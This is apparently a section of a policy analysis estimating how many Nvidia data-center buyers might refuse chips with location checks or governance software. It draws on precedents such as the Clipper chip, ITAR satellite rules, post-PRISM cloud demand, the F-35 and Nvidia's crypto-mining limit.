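Nvidia's total revenue from sovereign AI, meaning computing that countries build for their own needs, almost tripled in a year, according to 财联社's account of Nvidia's November 2026 earnings call. Some of the buyers are private companies working with a government, but sales could hardly have grown so fast if many governments had already been refusing American chips.

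### Banks, hospitals and defense ministries

No bank, insurer or hospital is publicly known to have switched chip suppliers because of data the chips send to their maker. Surveys and tenders usually cover cloud companies and where customer data is stored. They rarely cover who can see a GPU's temperature or which city it is in.

Privacy law gives these buyers only limited reason to refuse. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about people, and the American health privacy law HIPAA covers patients' records. A report that a hospital's GPU is in Hamburg and running at 60% of capacity normally reveals nothing about a patient. A hospital might still object to sending it, but would have to rely more on its own security policy than on privacy law.

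A more relevant rule for banks is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. It requires financial companies to keep a register of their outside technology services and assess the risks. These services include support that a hardware maker provides through firmware or software updates. A German bank that ran Fleet Intelligence on its own GPUs might therefore have to add Nvidia to its register and review the contract. This would take its lawyers some time, but the act doesn't forbid the arrangement.

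European regulators have so far focused on suppliers other than chipmakers. In November 2025 they named 19 technology companies as critical to the financial system, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no chipmaker.

Customers who distrust a supplier can negotiate changes instead of switching, as the Dutch government did with Microsoft. In 2018, an assessment for the Dutch justice ministry found that Microsoft Office was sending diagnostic data about users to the company without properly informing them. After the ministry negotiated, Microsoft changed its contract terms and gave customers more control over the data, and Dutch ministries kept using Office. A large bank could likewise ask Nvidia to collect less data before it considered rewriting its software for AMD, though a small hospital would have much less bargaining power.

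Defense ministries have stricter needs, and some meet them by keeping the computer offline. In 2024, France's armed forces ministry chose the American company HPE and the French company Orange over Atos to build a classified AI supercomputer. The machine reportedly uses Nvidia GPUs. It has no internet connection, and French citizens with security clearances maintain it. A ministry that can keep a machine offline doesn't need to switch chips to prevent them from reporting to the chipmaker, as long as neither the chipmaker nor the US government requires regular checks.

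These customers' concerns about American technology have so far led to contract changes and the use of European cloud companies and isolated machines, but not to any publicly known change of chipmaker. This is weak evidence that they would stay with Nvidia if its chips had governance features, because Nvidia has not required them to run its software, and a defense ministry that rejected a supplier over security might never say so.

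### How many buyers might refuse outright

Nvidia doesn't publish its sales to buyers who would refuse a location check at any price, but its accounts can be used to estimate the group's maximum size. Hyperscalers, which provide 56% of its data-center revenue, are unlikely to refuse on principle, since Google already tracks its own chips. The leading AI labs, which are mostly American, provide about 15%, according to Cailian Press (财联社), though some of that may already be counted in the hyperscalers' share. Most potential refusers are therefore among the other customers, who provide 44%.

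Governments and the companies that build for them are the largest group of buyers that might refuse chips with governance features. In August 2025 Nvidia forecast more than $20 billion of sovereign AI sales for the fiscal year ending in January 2026, or about 10% of that year's data-center revenue. If those sales have almost tripled since then and total data-center revenue has slightly more than doubled, sovereign AI now makes up about 14% of the total, or $15 billion a quarter.

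Most of that comes from buyers who have shown no sign of refusing. The estimate below assumes that 2% to 25% of sovereign spending would go elsewhere. It also includes guesses for regulated companies that buy their own GPUs and for foreign neoclouds whose tenants might refuse. Only the 14% is based on published figures.

| Group | Assumed share of Nvidia's data-center revenue | Refusers, low case | Refusers, middle case | Refusers, high case |
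|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI buyers | 14% | 2% of group | 10% of group | 25% of group |
| Regulated companies with their own GPUs | 5% | 2% of group | 5% of group | 20% of group |
| Foreign neoclouds | 12% | 1% of group | 3% of group | 10% of group |
| Share of Nvidia's data-center revenue lost | | 0.5% | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| Revenue lost per quarter | | $0.5 billion | $2.2 billion | $6.1 billion |

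The groups overlap because governments often work through companies such as G42 and Humain that also rent out computing, so the totals may be somewhat too high. They could also be too low, because a neocloud could lose so many tenants that it moved all of its orders, including those for customers who didn't mind the check.

The high case is close to the earlier illustration, in which refusers accounted for one-sixteenth of Nvidia's sales. It would require a major change in behavior, with a quarter of sovereign spending coming from buyers who rejected the check at any price. The middle case is easier to believe, but it still leans toward the view that governments would leave, even though no allied government is known to have done so.

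China isn't in the table. It once provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data-center revenue but only about 2% in the latest quarter, so Nvidia has little revenue left to lose there from a location check.

AMD would also get only part of the lost revenue. In the middle case, sovereign buyers account for about $1.5 billion of the $2.2 billion lost each quarter. If half of that came from governments that objected to American control in general, they would spend about $750 million a quarter with non-American suppliers, or put off buying until one of those suppliers had enough chips to sell.

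## What buyers did when earlier products carried outside controls

Few buyers have yet had to choose between an AI chip with a location check and one without, but many have faced similar choices over phone encryption, satellites, cloud services, fighter jets and gaming cards. Some left their suppliers, while many others complained and kept buying.

### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip encrypted phone calls but gave the US government a way to listen in. Blaze explains how it worked in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). Each chip had its own key, and two agencies each held a share of it. Along with the call, the chip sent a block of data containing its serial number and an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Police who had tapped the line could take the serial number to the two agencies, combine their shares and decrypt the conversation.

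AT&T had already designed a comparable product without this control, the TSD-3600D, announced in 1992. It connected a phone's handset to its base and encrypted calls with a standard cipher. The government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so it persuaded AT&T to switch to the Clipper chip and promised to buy many of the new devices. AT&T recalled the original model. No other company ever made a full product around the chip.

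The government ended up as the only major customer for the Clipper version, and most of its units sat unopened in storage for more than ten years, according to Blaze's *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*. A government planning document in the files of EPIC (1993), a privacy group, put the cost of 9,000 devices at about $9 million.

CSIS claims that European and Asian companies marketed alternatives to Clipper on privacy and sovereignty grounds while US technology companies lost business, but it gives no figures. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries. Their makers had another advantage over American companies, which needed a State Department license to export strong encryption because US law treated it as a munition. The government offered Clipper as a way around that obstacle, since companies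 could freely export products that contained it. Clipper was used in one phone accessory that cost over $1,000, so any large American losses probably came from the licensing rules rather than the chip.

The most important alternatives to the Clipper chip were free. Crypto Museum attributes Clipper's early failure to encryption programs such as PGP and Nautilus. Blaze also found in 1994 that a user could forge the block of data that enabled government access after about 65,000 tries. This disabled the government's access but kept the strong encryption.

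The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law uses Clipper as a warning against location checks, but Clipper let an outsider hear what people said, while a location check exposes no customer data. Clipper is closer to workload verification that would let officials inspect a developer's training data. Demand was also very different, because most people in 1993 could do without a phone encryptor and so could avoid Clipper without finding another supplier.

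### Satellites under arms-export rules

From 1999 the US regulated commercial satellites as weapons under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). An American manufacturer needed State Department approval to discuss technical details with a foreign customer, arrange insurance in London or ship the satellite to its launch site. The rules also kept American satellites off Chinese rockets. These restrictions were legal rather than built into the satellite, but they still limited what the owner could do and how soon.

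Satellite buyers had good alternatives to American manufacturers. Alcatel and Astrium in Europe already competed with Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Loral, and in 2002 Alcatel began to market an "ITAR-free" satellite, supposedly built without controlled American parts.

Some buyers left US satellite suppliers because of export rules. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reports that after 1999 no Chinese operator bought a satellite subject to US export rules, and that European and Israeli companies won more than six Chinese orders. Arabsat ordered two satellites from Astrium in 2003 instead of from its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared licensing delays. Telesat of Canada also went to Astrium. A manager at Com Dev, a Canadian maker of satellite parts, said in Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) that the company had cut its US purchases because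 "the delays in getting licenses are unacceptable."

It is harder to say how much of the American decline these buyers explain. The Space Review puts the US share of commercial satellite manufacturing at 83% before 1999 and 50% afterwards. A study reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* found a fall from an average of 75% to 45% in 2000. Breaking Defense cites an estimate that the US share of space commerce dropped from about 70% to less than 30% by 2008.

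In *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, which CSIS itself published, Hoffner (2020) disputes that the rules caused the American share to fall. An Air Force study had found that the share fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005, but Hoffner shows that it was already recovering by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, while the rules still applied. The fall also coincided with the dot-com crash, which bankrupted the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar. Iridium had launched 88 satellites in 1997–1999, which probably inflated the baseline.

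ITAR-free satellites couldn't have caused any decline in American market share before 2005. The first one was launched in April of that year, and the industry's figures count revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order. Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to over 20% in 2004, but even if ITAR caused all of that gain, it would account for only about a third of the 33-point American loss in The Space Review's figures.

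Estimates of the lost sales vary as much as those of market share. The Space Review puts the losses at $2.5 billion to $6 billion since 1999, including contrac​ts that American companies chose not to bid for. The Air Force study surveyed 202 companies, which reported losing $2.35 billion of foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, or 17% of US foreign space sales. These companies wanted looser rules, so they had a reason to blame the rules for any contract they lost.

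Besides avoiding paperwork, some customers had a large financial incentive to avoid American parts. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* reports that China's launch bids were as much as 40% below those of Western competitors. Indonesia's Indosat ordered an ITAR-free satellite so it could use a Chinese rocket. A neocloud that leaves Nvidia to avoid Fleet Intelligence gets no comparable discount on anything else it needs.

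Alcatel's promise of ITAR-free satellites also turned out to be false. The State Department found that the Spacebus 4000, the most profitable model sold as ITAR-free, had contained controlled American parts all along, because several suppliers had neglected to get licenses. By 2013 Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over the business, had scrapped the whole line. Buyers today have similar reason to be careful about a European AI chip marketed as free of US export law.

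Satellite sales show that allied buyers will leave American suppliers over delays, even when they trust the product. Export licenses for chips could cause similar delays, but they wouldn't send buyers to AMD, because AMD's chips need licenses too.

### US cloud services after 2013

In June 2013 Edward Snowden disclosed PRISM, a program that the National Security Agency used to obtain data from American internet companies. Foreign customers of American cloud companies learned that the US government might read what they stored there. This was a much greater intrusion than a location check, and European cloud companies were ready to take the business.

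ITIF (2013), a Washington think tank, estimated that American cloud companies could lose $22 billion to $35 billion of revenue by 2016. It reached the higher figure by assuming that they would lose 20% of the foreign market, according to Forrester, a market research firm. Forrester's *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects* put the possible loss at $180 billion across the wider IT services industry, but only if customers' worries about spying outweighed the cloud's business benefits. ITIF later said the damage would probably far exceed its first estimate (Fortune, 2015).

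Amazon's worldwide cloud revenue instead grew from about $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. The best European figures start only in 2017, but they don't show customers returning to European providers. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) found that European companies' share of the European market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there. EUISS (2025), the EU's foreign policy research institute, gives a lower starting figure, 22%, but the same 15% for 2024. Synergy estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google now have 70% of the European market.

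American companies might have grown even faster without the disclosures, so none of this proves that the disclosures cost them nothing. The European companies also more than tripled their local revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, to €61 billion. If they had kept their 29% share, they would have earned almost €18 billion in 2024 instead of about €9 billion.

A few governments did act on their anger over US spying. In 2014 Germany said it would drop Verizon as a supplier of government network services. In December 2013 Brazil chose 36 Swedish Gripen fighters over Boeing's F/A-18, in a deal worth about $4.5 billion, and a Brazilian official told Reuters that the spying had ruined Boeing's chances. Sweden had also offered a lower price and more technology transfer, so the spying was not the only possible reason for Brazil's choice.

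From 2016, Microsoft offered a version of its cloud in Germany in which a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary controlled access to customers' data, so Microsoft couldn't hand the data over by itself. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for this version in 2018. It cost more than the ordinary cloud and lacked some of its features, and too few buyers thought the protection was worth it.

This is probably the best precedent for how ordinary companies would react to Fleet Intelligence. The cloud customers objected to something worse and had local alternatives, but they mostly stayed for the price, the features and the software they had already built. The precedent is a weaker guide to neoclouds, which have to satisfy their own tenants. Cloud customers could also encrypt their data before uploading it or keep their most sensitive files elsewhere, while a neocloud may not be able to exempt any of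 its Nvidia chips from the checks.

### The F-35 fighter

Foreign owners of the F-35, an American stealth fighter, depend on the US for spare parts, software updates and the data files that help the jet recognize threats. In 2025, as relations between the US and its allies worsened, European politicians began to ask whether the US could ground their jets. The Pentagon said the F-35 had no kill switch, but the US could still make the jets steadily less useful by withholding support.

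CSIS says Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reversed or reconsidered purchases, partly because of American control through embedded software. Only Switzerland had placed an order, and its main complaint was the price.

| Country | Why it reconsidered | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | US restrictions on how it could operate the jets, technical requirements and cost | Suspended talks on buying 50 in December 2021 |
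| Portugal | Doubts about whether the US would remain a predictable ally | Had not ordered any, and had not chosen a new fighter by the end of 2025 |
| Spain | A policy of spending defense money in Europe | Ruled out the F-35 in August 2025, with no order to cancel |
| Switzerland | A price increase | Kept its order for 36 but decided in December 2025 to buy fewer, to stay within budget |
| Canada | Dependence on the US during a trade dispute | Began a review of its order for 88 in March 2025, which was still going on at the end of the year |
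| Denmark | US threats to take over Greenland | Announced in October 2025 that it would buy 16 more |

Denmark had more reason to fear American control than almost any Nvidia customer does. The US president had refused to rule out using force to take Danish territory, and the chairman of the Danish parliament's defense committee had publicly regretted the country's earlier F-35 purchase. Denmark still bought more F-35s, presumably because it already had the pilots, bases and training for them. Belgium and the United Kingdom also announced additional purchases in 2025.

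The United Arab Emirates is the closest example of a buyer leaving a supplier because of outside controls. The US wanted assurances about the F-35's security and about Huawei equipment in the country, and an Emirati official listed "sovereign operational restrictions" among the reasons for suspending talks to buy the jet. The UAE had ordered 80 French Rafales earlier that month, but its air force said they were not a substitute for the F-35.

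No Western company except Lockheed Martin sells a stealth fighter, so a buyer who gives up the F-35 for another Western jet has to accept a less capable one. The buyer might still be subject to US control. Sweden's newest Gripen uses an engine from the American company General Electric, so the US government can block its export.

An earlier dispute over the F-35 is a closer parallel to Fleet Intelligence. The jet's maintenance software sent data back to the US, and some countries worried about what the data revealed, but they kept the jets. In 2018 Lockheed Martin received a contract worth about $26 million to build a system that let foreign owners review and block outgoing messages.

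Unlike a fighter jet, which loses much of its value without updates and spare parts, a GPU would keep working for years if Nvidia cut off support. Chip buyers therefore have less to fear from Nvidia, but they also lack the military alliance that gives European governments a reason to buy American jets despite their fears.

### Nvidia's mining limit

Nvidia once added a restriction that its main rival refused to match. In early 2021, people were buying gaming cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and gamers couldn't find any in the shops. In February, Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at about half its normal speed. In May, it extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards (Wuebbling, *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*). AMD told PC Gamer that it wouldn't block "any workload" (*AMD refuses to limit cryptocurrency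 mining*).

Miners had a strong reason to switch to AMD. An unrestricted RTX 3080 made about 98 million guesses a second at Ethereum's mining puzzle, and a limited one made about half as many, 49 million. AMD's high-end cards managed 58 to 64 million. According to Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023), AMD's RX 6800 sold on eBay for an average of $1,260 in June 2021, or about $21 per million guesses a second. At the RTX 3080's average price of $1,978, a limited card would have cost about $40 per million.

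AMD gained only a little market share. Dow reports in *Add-in board unit sales continue to grow* that in the first quarter of 2022 AMD shipped 44% more desktop graphics cards than a year earlier, while Nvidia shipped 27% more. Those growth rates imply that AMD's share rose from about 22% to 24%. Dow summarizes AMD's gain as 4%, which doesn't quite fit. Nvidia's share was 75%, down from the 77.2% that GfxSpeak's *Add-in board market reaches $51.8 billion in 2021* reported for the previous quarter.

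AMD's gain would have been much bigger if most miners had switched to its cards. Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum Miners Spent $15 Billion on GPUs Alone During Latest Cryptocraze* estimates that miners bought about 14.2 million GPUs over six quarters, while the industry shipped 73.6 million desktop cards. Some of the miners' GPUs were in laptops or special mining cards, so miners bought at most 19% of the desktop cards. If three-quarters of their purchases had been Nvidia cards, and they had bought AMD cards instead, AMD's market share would have risen by about 14 percentage points.

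The card shortage explains part of the difference. Both companies could sell everything they made, so AMD had few extra cards for miners. Miners also kept using older, unrestricted Nvidia cards. Nvidia sold them separate mining processors too, but these brought in $266 million in the quarter to August 2021, below the $400 million forecast. According to Statementdog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2022 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of Nvidia's earnings call, the shortfall was due to lower mining profits. Some miners also got around the limit. Within weeks of the RTX 3060's launch, Nvidia accidentally released a driver that switched the limit off on that card, and by May 2022 mining software could bypass it completely on most cards.

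Resale prices are hard to interpret for the same reason. Wilson (2022), in *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns*, found that four Nvidia models sold for 154% to 257% of their list prices between June and September 2021, and that the RTX 3080's price rose by 0.22% for every 1% rise in the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, but didn't test the effect of the limit. In June, the RTX 3080 Ti, which had the limit from the start, resold for 1.9 times its list price, compared with 2.8 times for the ordinary 3080. AMD's unrestricted RX 6900 XT also resold for 1.9 times its list price, so the limit may not explain the 3080 Ti's lower markup.

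Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022. TechSpot's *2022 might have been the worst year for desktop dedicated graphics* reports that AMD shipped 62% fewer cards in the fourth quarter of 2022 than a year earlier, while Nvidia shipped 22% fewer. AMD may have relied more on miners than its modest gain in share suggested, though both companies were also switching to new models.

The limit is a useful precedent because Nvidia imposed it unilaterally, but it targeted customers Nvidia wanted to discourage. Gamers lost nothing and hoped to find more cards in the shops. Over 80% of the newest GeForce cards Nvidia shipped in the quarter to August 2021 had the limit, and its gaming revenue still reached a record of about $3.1 billion. Fleet Intelligence applies to customers Nvidia wants to keep, and it doesn't slow down their work.

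### When buyers left

Buyers were most likely to leave when a control stopped or delayed something they planned to do. Chinese operators couldn't launch American satellites on Chinese rockets, and Telesat didn't want to wait for approvals. A location check doesn't stop a neocloud from doing legitimate work, but the reported ban on Chinese tenants does. A kill switch would fit this pattern fully if anyone used it, and partly if buyers thought someone might.

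Exposing secrets was not enough by itself to drive buyers away. The Clipper encryption chip and the PRISM surveillance program both gave the US government access to private communications, but Clipper failed while American cloud providers thrived. Companies wanted the cloud far more than the public wanted a phone encryptor. Demand for AI chips is much more like demand for the cloud, and location checks expose less than PRISM did. Usage metering exposes more than location checks but less than PRISM, because it reveals business information but no customer content.

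Buyers also needed a good alternative that a supplier could deliver. European satellite makers offered one. AMD had one for miners in 2021 but couldn't make enough, and it has the same problem with AI chips now. European cloud companies had room for more customers but offered fewer services. A neocloud whose tenants run models that work well on AMD chips faces a choice closer to the one satellite buyers had, at least once AMD has chips to spare. If its tenants have a lot of CUDA code, the choice is closer to the one cloud customers had.

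Switching suppliers was easier when a new purchase didn't depend on earlier ones. Arabsat could buy one satellite from Lockheed Martin and the next from Astrium, but a company with years of software on Amazon's cloud had to move that software to switch providers. AI chips are more like the cloud in this respect, except for developers whose models already run on several kinds of chip.

Finally, switching suppliers had to free the buyer from the control. A Chinese satellite operator could buy from Europe and, as far as it knew, avoid American rules. Switching to AMD would work for a neocloud that objects only to Nvidia, but not for a ministry that fears the US government.

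The satellite figures are a rough upper guide for neoclouds, since satellites met more of these conditions than AI chips do. If lost sales equaled 17% of the sales that remained, American companies lost about 14.5% of what they would otherwise have sold abroad. If foreign neoclouds provide 12% of Nvidia's data-center revenue, as assumed earlier, and Nvidia lost the same share of that business, it would lose about 1.7% of its data-center revenue, or $1.9 billion of the $107.6 billion it took in during the quarter to October 2026. This is more than the high case for neoclouds in the earlier estimate, which assumed that a tenth of them would refuse.
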